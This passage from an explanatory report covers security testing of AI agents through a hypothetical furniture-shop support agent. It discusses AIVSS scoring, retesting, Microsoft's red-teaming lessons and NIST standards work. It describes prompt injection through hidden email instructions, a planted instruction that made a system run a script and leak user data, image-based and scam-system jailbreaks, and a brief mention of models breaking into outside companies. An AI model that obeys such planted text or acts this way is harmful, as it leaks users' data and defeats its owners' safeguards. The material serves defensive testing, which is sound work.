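The formula also pushes scores towards the top of the scale. If the tester uses these factor scores for every finding on the support agent and gives no credit for safeguards, even a flaw with a CVSS score of 0.1 gets 5.4, so no finding can be rated low. In OWASP's first eight examples, three flaws are critical under CVSS and seven under AIVSS. A list on which nearly everything is critical would do little to help a shop with money for only one repair choose which flaw to fix.

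The safeguards factor is another weak point. OWASP calls 0.67 provisional and says it will adjust the value as organisations report their experience. If the shop limits the database function to the sender's own records, a tester could apply 0.67 and lower the score from 8.8 to 5.9. But the repair also reduces the loss of confidentiality, which lowers the CVSS score, so a tester who changes both numbers may count the same repair twice.

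AIVSS can still help show where to make a repair. When the addition is much larger than the CVSS score, OWASP recommends restricting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory before patching the technical flaw. The report can include both scores and the ten factors. It also needs the attack success rate, which neither formula uses, and a rough estimate of what the theft would cost the shop, since PTES bases risk on the likely frequency and size of losses.

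A different scale may be better suited to jailbreaks of a model without tools. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a draft from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The draft scores jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks from 0 to 3 on each of four criteria: how much ability the attacker gains beyond what other models and tools already provide, how many kinds of attack the jailbreak opens up, how easy it is to deploy, and how easy it is to discover. Llama Scout's ransomware might score 0 on the first criterion if other available tools can write an equally good program. Dreadnode's system rates the same finding critical because the model complied fully with a harmful request. The Forum is accepting comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the draft before then.

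### Retesting after a repair or a model update

According to Scarfone and colleagues, testers can verify a repair only by repeating the original test exactly. This is difficult with a rented model because the provider may have withdrawn the old version. The tester could then restore the shop's prompt, documents and memory, but not the model.

Suppose the shop adds an instruction to the agent's system prompt to ignore instructions in customers' mail, and the provider replaces the model the same week. The hostile email then fails in every run. The new instruction may have worked, or the new model may resist that email without it. To find out, the tester can run the email on the new model without the instruction. If the old model is still available, the tester should also run the email on it with the instruction.

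A fix in the prompt may stop working when the model is replaced, because models respond differently to the same instruction. A limit in the database function remains effective until someone changes the code or the permissions, so the tester should check it again after an update to that code.

Scarfone and colleagues advise trying a repair on a test system first, because the repair may have unwanted effects. For the support agent, this means running ordinary tasks as well as attacks, since an agent that ignores every instruction in a customer's mail might also ignore a request to deliver on Friday. The guide also mentions having the responsible employee sign a statement that the work is finished, which costs less than a retest but carries more risk. A signature is particularly weak evidence for a change to a prompt, because the employee can confirm the new wording but not its effect.

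The shop can turn each confirmed finding into two automatic regression tests. The first calls the database function directly, once, to request another customer's record, and passes if the function refuses. The second sends the hostile email 30 times and checks the test mailbox. If the old success rate of 20% returned, at least one of the 30 emails would almost certainly succeed.

The second test should run on a schedule too, since the provider may change the model without telling the shop. Each run should log the model identifier. The shop can keep a few differently worded emails for this test and have a tester replace them occasionally, because a developer who sees the same email fail every week may tune the prompt to it.

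### What buyers can demand

OWASP's February 2026 vendor criteria are meant for assessing both testing services and automated tools (OWASP, 2026), so they would also apply to a product like Dreadnode's. According to Help Net Security, OWASP expects vendors to use measures they can explain and to show how others could reproduce a result, and it warns against severity scores whose calculation the buyer cannot see. For agents, the measures include how often tools misfire and how often the agent makes an unsafe tool call.

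Dreadnode would meet some of these demands. Dheekonda and colleagues publish the score thresholds for each severity level, link each finding to its full trace, and let users rerun the tests automatically. But the Llama Scout assessment provides no rate of unsafe tool calls, because the model had no tools. Help Net Security's article on testing agents warns that readers can mistake a dashboard with 232 critical findings for security. Someone still has to decide which findings are real, which the owner will fix, and which the owner will accept as known risks.

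OWASP also asks for safe environments in which to test destructive tool calls, and for logs that let a buyer replay a multi-step attack. A replay shows exactly what happened but not whether the attack would succeed again, so the furniture shop needs both the logs and new runs of the attack.

Before signing, the shop should ask where and for how long the tester will store prompts and answers, who can read them, and whether an outside model provider will receive them. This matters even in a test with invented customers, because the system prompt and policy documents are real.

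Similar questions arise when testers use AI in their own work. *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a November study of financial services by CREST, an industry body for security testing. CREST held two roundtables and surveyed 26 providers of threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate the attackers most likely to target a particular organisation. The study examined AI as a tool for testers rather than a target, so the results don't show how well anyone tests agents.

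Among these providers, 81% used AI beyond experiments, most often for reporting and assessment. None of the 11 regulated providers that answered a question about autonomy let AI carry out tests on its own. About 92% thought a tester needs the client's explicit approval before sending client information to an outside AI service. The shop could therefore ask whether a model will draft its report, which company runs that model, and who will check the draft against the logs.

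A person who approves each automated step may slow the attack, which changes how much time the defenders have to notice it. The CREST study recommends recording such changes to the test conditions and considering how they affect the conclusions. The same applies to the short session on the shop's live agent, where an employee holds every outgoing message until she has read it. If she stops a message containing an invented customer's record, the report should describe the harm reached as an unsent message and state that the session did not test whether the shop would have noticed the theft without her.

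## Microsoft's review of 100 products and the dispute over whether penetration testing is the right model

Most of the tests planned for the furniture shop's agent assume an attacker who wants to steal data or cause trouble. An agent can also do harm when nobody attacks it. Testers disagree about whether penetration testing is a good way to look for such harm, and about whether it suits a target that behaves differently from one run to the next.

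### Microsoft's way of describing an attack

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of the AI red team that Microsoft formally set up in 2018. At first the team looked for ordinary software flaws and for inputs that fooled older machine-learning models. Between 2021 and October 2024 it ran more than 80 operations on over 100 products, which included standalone models as well as copilots, plug-ins and applications built on models. The 2021 operations dealt mainly with application security, but later ones increasingly looked for harmful content too.

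The team describes its cases under five headings, which it calls a threat-model ontology. The table shows these headings for two of the team's examples, a hypothetical attack by email and a real test of an image generator.

| Heading | Meaning | Hidden instruction in an email | Stereotypes in pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | The model or application under test | An assistant that summarises a user's mail | A program that makes pictures from text |
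| Actor | The person the testers imitate | A scammer | An ordinary user |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | The stages of the attack, the methods, and the steps for repeating it | The scammer sends a mail with hidden text that tells the assistant to show a malicious link | The user asks for a picture of a secretary and a boss without stating anyone's gender |
| Weakness | The fault that makes the harm possible | The model often fails to tell the developer's instructions from the user's data | Bias in the model |
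| Impact | The resulting harm | Stolen data or malware, if the user clicks | Pictures that reinforce stereotypes |

In the image test, the team sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. Where possible, the team takes the names of tactics and techniques from MITRE's ATT&CK and ATLAS catalogues, so a network tester can follow much of the record. The main difference from older practice is that the actor may be a well-meaning user. Under PTES, testers model groups with the motive and means to attack, but a person who asks for a picture of a secretary has no hostile motive.

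### Lessons that suit a security tester

Bullwinkel and colleagues advise testers to start with a possible harm and work backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it, much as in PTES's threat modelling. The model's capabilities also limit which attacks make sense. A small model may not understand Base64, for instance, so testing it with encoded instructions would probably waste time.

The team found that simple methods often worked as well as gradient-based ones, which use a model's weights to calculate the most effective change to an input. Gradient-based attacks typically need full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't provide. In one test, a model that usually refused a dangerous request in text often complied when the testers wrote the instructions on a picture.

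One operation closely resembles a network test. The testers wrote prompts in a language with little training data to identify the system's internal Python functions. They then planted an instruction in content the system read, which made it write a script to run those functions. They executed the script and extracted private user data. A test of the model alone could not have found this path, because the functions and the data belonged to the application around it.

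Another case, which needed no prompt injection, involved a video-processing service that used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common media program. The testers scanned the services behind the application, uploaded a specially made file and checked the responses for details of internal resources. They found a server-side request forgery flaw, the same type that EchoLeak used in a Teams service. The developers updated FFmpeg and cut it off from the network. An ordinary vulnerability scanner might have flagged the old version.

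### Harm without an attacker

Microsoft's testers also pose as users with no malicious intent. They have written to chatbots as someone grieving, someone seeking mental health advice and someone intending to hurt themselves. Most research assumes an attacker, but Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when a user triggers it by accident than when an attacker works to produce it.

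The furniture shop could easily face a case like this. A widow writes to cancel the armchair her husband ordered before he died, and the support agent cheerfully offers her a matching footstool. Nobody has broken in and no data has leaked, so a penetration tester would have nothing to exploit and no access to measure.

Such findings are also harder to report. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, a tester who finds a prompt that produces a harmful answer still doesn't know how often the prompt works, why it works, what similar prompts would do, or whether other people would call the answer harmful. Deciding whether an answer is harmful requires a detailed written policy. By contrast, they describe traditional security flaws as usually reproducible, explainable and easy to rate.

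Some tests look for harm that nobody has properly defined yet. To find out whether a model could run scams, Microsoft's team jailbroke it and gave it instructions on persuasion. They then connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech programs so that it could talk with a victim. The test targeted a person's judgment, and the testers had to build most of the scam system themselves.

People are needed to assess the results. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a judge model works well enough for simple tasks, such as spotting hate speech, but is less reliable in specialised subjects such as medicine. Language also matters, although the refusals of Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models carried over surprisingly well from English, the only language used in their post-training, to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The team doesn't know whether this holds for languages with less training data.

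The paper is better evidence of what one experienced team does than of which method finds the most flaws. Bullwinkel and colleagues chose the five detailed cases themselves and did not compare their approach with another team's on the same product. Only one case is a conventional software flaw, two have no attacker, and none covers an agent with lasting memory. The operations ended in October 2024, when far fewer products acted on their own.

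### The case for extending cyber red teaming

Sinha and colleagues argued in 2025 that AI testing extends cyber red teaming, and the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has compared the two fields. Microsoft's operation with the Python functions supports Sinha and colleagues' view. The testers reached private data by combining a weakness in the model with the application's code, and a team that knew only prompts or only networks would probably have missed the combination. Security testers are also used to working within a signed scope, which might have helped several AI laboratories whose models broke into outside companies in 2026.

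A procedure built around an intruder leads testers to look for intruders, and it leaves little use for a psychologist's expertise in steps such as privilege escalation. Microsoft's team partly solved this problem by also considering actors who mean no harm. The team still needed definitions of harmful content, specialists to judge some answers, and support for staff who had to read disturbing material. A network-testing manual would not have helped with any of these.

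The case for extending penetration-testing standards to the support agent is strong where the shop fears stolen data or unauthorised actions, but much weaker for the widow's letter. The shop could order both kinds of test from the same firm if the firm lists them separately in the plan and doesn't treat the second as an optional extra to fit in at the end.

### The case against transferring the classic method

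SC Media, a security news site, argues in an explainer on AI red teaming that the standard penetration-testing method doesn't transfer to AI systems. Its best argument is that an agent's tendency to obey text in an email comes from the model's training, so scanning the code won't reveal it. The owner often can't remove it without retraining the model or changing the system's architecture. By contrast, a tester who finds SQL injection can point to the faulty code, a programmer can correct it, and a second test can confirm the repair.

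This is correct about the model, but the shop doesn't have to change it. A programmer can instead limit the database function to the sender's own records. That is also a change of architecture, but a small one, and a tester can check it at a specific place in the code.

SC Media goes further and claims that varying outputs make reproducible exploits "impossible using standard methodology". That holds only if an exploit has to work every time. Suppose a hostile email worked in 60 of 299 runs, or 20%. If a second tester starts from the same saved memory and uses the same model version, the difference between the two measured rates has a standard error of

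√(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 299) ≈ 3.3 percentage points.

About 19 times out of 20, the second tester should therefore get a rate within 6.4 points of the first, or between roughly 14% and 26%, so the exploit is reproducible within a stated margin. SC Media is right that the older standards don't explain how to do this, and that a tester who follows them literally will run the attack once. Repetition also answers only the first question Bullwinkel and colleagues raise, since it measures how often the email works but doesn't explain why.

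SC Media also claims that AI red teaming requires access to the model's weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), its training pipeline or a live endpoint (an address where programs can send the model requests). Any one of the three meets that requirement. A tester has to be able to query the model, and anyone who rents one can do so. The Microsoft team seldom needed more than that. The shop can also keep its live agent out of the test by connecting a copy of the agent to the same rented model. Access to the training pipeline matters if the tester has to check for poisoned training data, but the shop's provider is unlikely to grant it.

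SC Media also says that an AI model has no equivalent of "shell access", the ability to run commands on a machine, and that success means manipulating outputs or extracting training data. This describes a model without tools, such as Llama Scout in Dreadnode's assessment, but not the Microsoft operation in which the testers executed a script and took private data. The same explainer later advises testers to check whether prompts can make a model use connected tools outside their intended scope, which is a kind of privilege an attacker can gain.

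Under SP 800-115, testers return from attack to discovery whenever they learn something new, so SC Media's explainer is also too narrow in describing the old method as a linear progression from reconnaissance to post-exploitation.

SC Media's advice on timing is more convincing. A model's safeguards may work less well as the requests it receives become less like those used to train and validate it, so SC Media recommends recording how the model behaves at launch and repeating the attacks periodically. For the furniture shop, a sale that brings in thousands of unusual complaints would be a good time to retest, even if the provider hasn't changed the model.

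### The risk of false assurance

Feffer and colleagues raised a different objection in 2024, arguing that red teaming without agreed scope and measures gives false assurance. An owner can truthfully announce that experts attacked the product without telling buyers which parts the experts attacked, how often they tried or what they would have counted as a failure.

Later work gives this objection considerable support. Changing only the counting rule moved the success rate in Gray Swan's 2025 competition from about 3% to 100%, and Dreadnode's 85% success rate for Llama Scout seems to include refusals. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge the scepticism about AI red teaming and list as an open question how far teams should standardise their practices to communicate methods and findings clearly.

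Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish red teaming from benchmarks, which run the same fixed tests on every product. They value benchmarks because they make models easy to compare, but a benchmark contains only the harms that its makers had already thought of. Microsoft, for example, had no existing set of questions for testing whether its model could talk somebody into a scam. Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn that individual frameworks are often too restrictive, and Rob Havelt had the same worry about PTES.

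A standard for what testers record would avoid most of this problem. The vendor would have to state the routes it tested, the number of runs, the counting rule and everything it left out, but could still write its own test emails. But even a perfect record can't show how good the tester was, because someone could send 299 unimaginative emails and document them all.

### Testing on the assumption that the model will be fooled

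The leaders of OWASP's 2026 LLM list avoid much of the dispute by assuming that someone will fool the model. Help Net Security describes their approach as controlling the blast radius, or the extent of the damage, rather than perfect prevention. The rise of excessive agency to third place on the list fits this approach. It moved up because, according to both practitioners' votes and incident records, agents are where the damage occurs.

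Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend a similar assumption. They write that if a model reads untrusted text, developers must expect that it could produce any output. If the same context contains private information, developers must expect the model to output it.

A tester who accepts this will rely mainly on direct tool calls, which need no persuasive email and few repeats.

If a better model lowers the hostile email's success rate from 20% to 2%, an attacker who sends a hundred emails still has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the tries are independent. One success could give the attacker the shop's whole customer table. If the database function were limited to the sender's records, even a hundred successes would gain him little.

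Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite theoretical work showing that if a model has a nonzero chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. The result doesn't show that an outside attacker could find that prompt or that it would fit in an email. It is a good reason not to treat the model as a security barrier, but it doesn't help much in predicting how often real attacks will work. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the practical aim as making an attack cost more than the attacker could gain.

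Containment is less effective against harm that the agent can do with the access it needs for its job. The support agent has to write to customers, so limiting its database access won't stop it from promising a full refund for a sofa that a customer's dog damaged. The shop could require an employee to approve every refund, but checking the tone of every reply would remove most of the benefit of using the agent. These risks depend on how the model usually behaves, so somebody has to measure that behavior.

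### Ten days on the support agent

Suppose the furniture shop can pay for ten days of testing on a copy of its agent. Four testers who each hold a different one of these positions might divide the time as follows.

| Work | Extend cyber red teaming | Study the model's behaviour | Agree measures first | Test containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree scope and definitions of success, and set up the copy | 1 day | 1 day | 3 days | 1 day |
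| Test the order form, chat window, mail server and database as ordinary software | 3 days | 0 | 0 | 2 days |
| Write and try hostile emails and delivery instructions | 3 days | 4 days | 2 days | 1 day |
| Write as ordinary customers, including upset and confused ones | 0 | 3 days | 1 day | 0 |
| Call the tools directly, and test memory, outgoing connections and the shutdown | 2 days | 0 | 0 | 5 days |
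| Repeat runs and check the judging by hand | 0 | 1 day | 3 days | 0 |
| Write the report | 1 day | 1 day | 1 day | 1 day |

The tester who extends cyber red teaming would most likely report a complete attack path from the delivery instructions to the customer table. The shop would understand it immediately, but might not learn whether the attack works one time in three or one in fifty.

Only the tester who studies behaviour is likely to discover the footstool reply, using three days of letters from widows, angry fathers and people who ordered the wrong colour. But the same tester might report an alarming injection rate without noticing that how much an attacker can steal depends on the database account rather than the model.

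Agreeing on the measures before testing gives the shop the figures it can best compare with next year's. The tester would spend much of the first three days with the staff deciding what counts as a leaked record or an unauthorised promise. The shop would probably learn in those meetings that two of its managers disagree about refunds.

The containment tester would find the unrestricted database function on the second morning. They would spend the remaining days on less obvious routes, such as images in the employee's browser, forged sender addresses and mail that stays in the queue after a shutdown. The report would contain few percentages and a fairly short list of repairs.

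If the shop had to combine them, it would do well to start with the direct tool calls, because their result affects how useful the other tests are. As long as the function returns any customer's record, the shop needs to repair it whether the hostile email works 2% or 20% of the time. After the repair, the tester can spend more of the remaining days on refunds and tactless replies, where behaviour matters most. Some hostile emails should still go through the whole system, because a tester who only calls the tools directly may miss a route that nobody mapped.

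### Whether to revise old standards or write new ones

Government standards bodies face a version of the same dispute. On 8 January 2026, NIST published its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*. The agency asked developers, deployers and security researchers in what ways existing cybersecurity practices may not suit agents, how methods for assessing an agent differ from traditional ones, and how owners should patch agents. The notice's seven references include SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, but not SP 800-115.

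NIST limited the request to systems whose actions have lasting effects outside the system. The support agent qualifies because it sends mail. The agency included the risk that a model nobody has attacked may still threaten confidentiality, integrity or availability, for example by pursuing a goal in a way its developer didn't intend. The request therefore covers some harm without an attacker, but not the widow's letter, because a tactless reply threatens none of the three.

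Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, report wide agreement among commenters that fundamental cybersecurity principles remain relevant but need adapting for agents, that agents bring new threats, and that security concerns hold back their adoption. This agreement is of limited help because it is consistent with either revising SP 800-115 or replacing it.

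The Computing Community Consortium, which represents computing researchers in the US, also addressed the request. Its blog post *Assessing Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence* (Mackoul, 2026) calls the security of agents "fundamentally different" in many ways from earlier cybersecurity problems. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* describes two industry coalitions' comments on security use cases for agents, written from the viewpoint of companies implementing them. *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (Technology Policy Institute, 2026), a survey of the replies, reports that repeated requests included a security profile written for agents and a standard depth of assessment. A standard depth of assessment would meet part of the objection by Feffer and colleagues.

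On 17 February, while the request was still open, NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three lines of work: industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST promised guidelines and other results in the following months. Testing is a small part of the plan. The programme's page, *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), mentions security evaluations that would inform protocol design and help consumers compare products.

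Work on agent identity has moved faster than work on testing. NIST's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October, sets out ten principles for managing agents' identities. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, which the owner can trace to whoever launched it, and access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. The principles also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, and NIST holds that "guardrails alone are insufficient", which is close to OWASP's position on containment. The furniture shop's shared database account fails at least the principle on minimal access. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten principles, and it plans demonstrations and a practice guide.

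NIST is also adapting an older document, SP 800-53, through control overlays. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls and supporting guidance, derived by tailoring a standard baseline to a particular use. The August 2025 concept paper proposed five overlays, including one for single agents and one for multi-agent systems.

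The agent overlays have made little visible progress. NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline*, released in January 2026, covers predictive AI rather than agents. It assumes that an organisation already has the controls from NIST's baseline for moderate-impact systems, so the overlay would build on ordinary security rather than replace it. As of 2 December 2026, the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed both agent overlays as proposed use cases and had no draft of either. The main change in the autumn was to the project's name, because an executive order of 29 September requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

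A finished overlay would list the safeguards the shop's agent needs, and a tester could use it as a checklist. It would not replace a testing guide, because the tester would still have to decide how to attack each safeguard and how many failed attempts are enough.

NIST is revising its old incident-response standard while also writing new guidance. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency plans to update SP 800-61, its general incident-handling guide. It is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. Microsoft's team separates security from safety in roughly the same way. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026), a separate document on agents in training and evaluation, refers throughout to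 controls in NIST's existing Cybersecurity Framework.

NIST could treat SP 800-115, which still has no successor, in the same way. A revised guide could keep planning, authorisation and the loop between discovery and attack, and add repeated runs and direct tests of saved memory and tool permissions. A second part could cover harm that occurs without an attacker. Testers could act as ordinary customers instead of intruders, and a written policy could define what counts as a bad answer. Until NIST writes such a guide, the furniture shop has to specify both kinds of test in its own contract.
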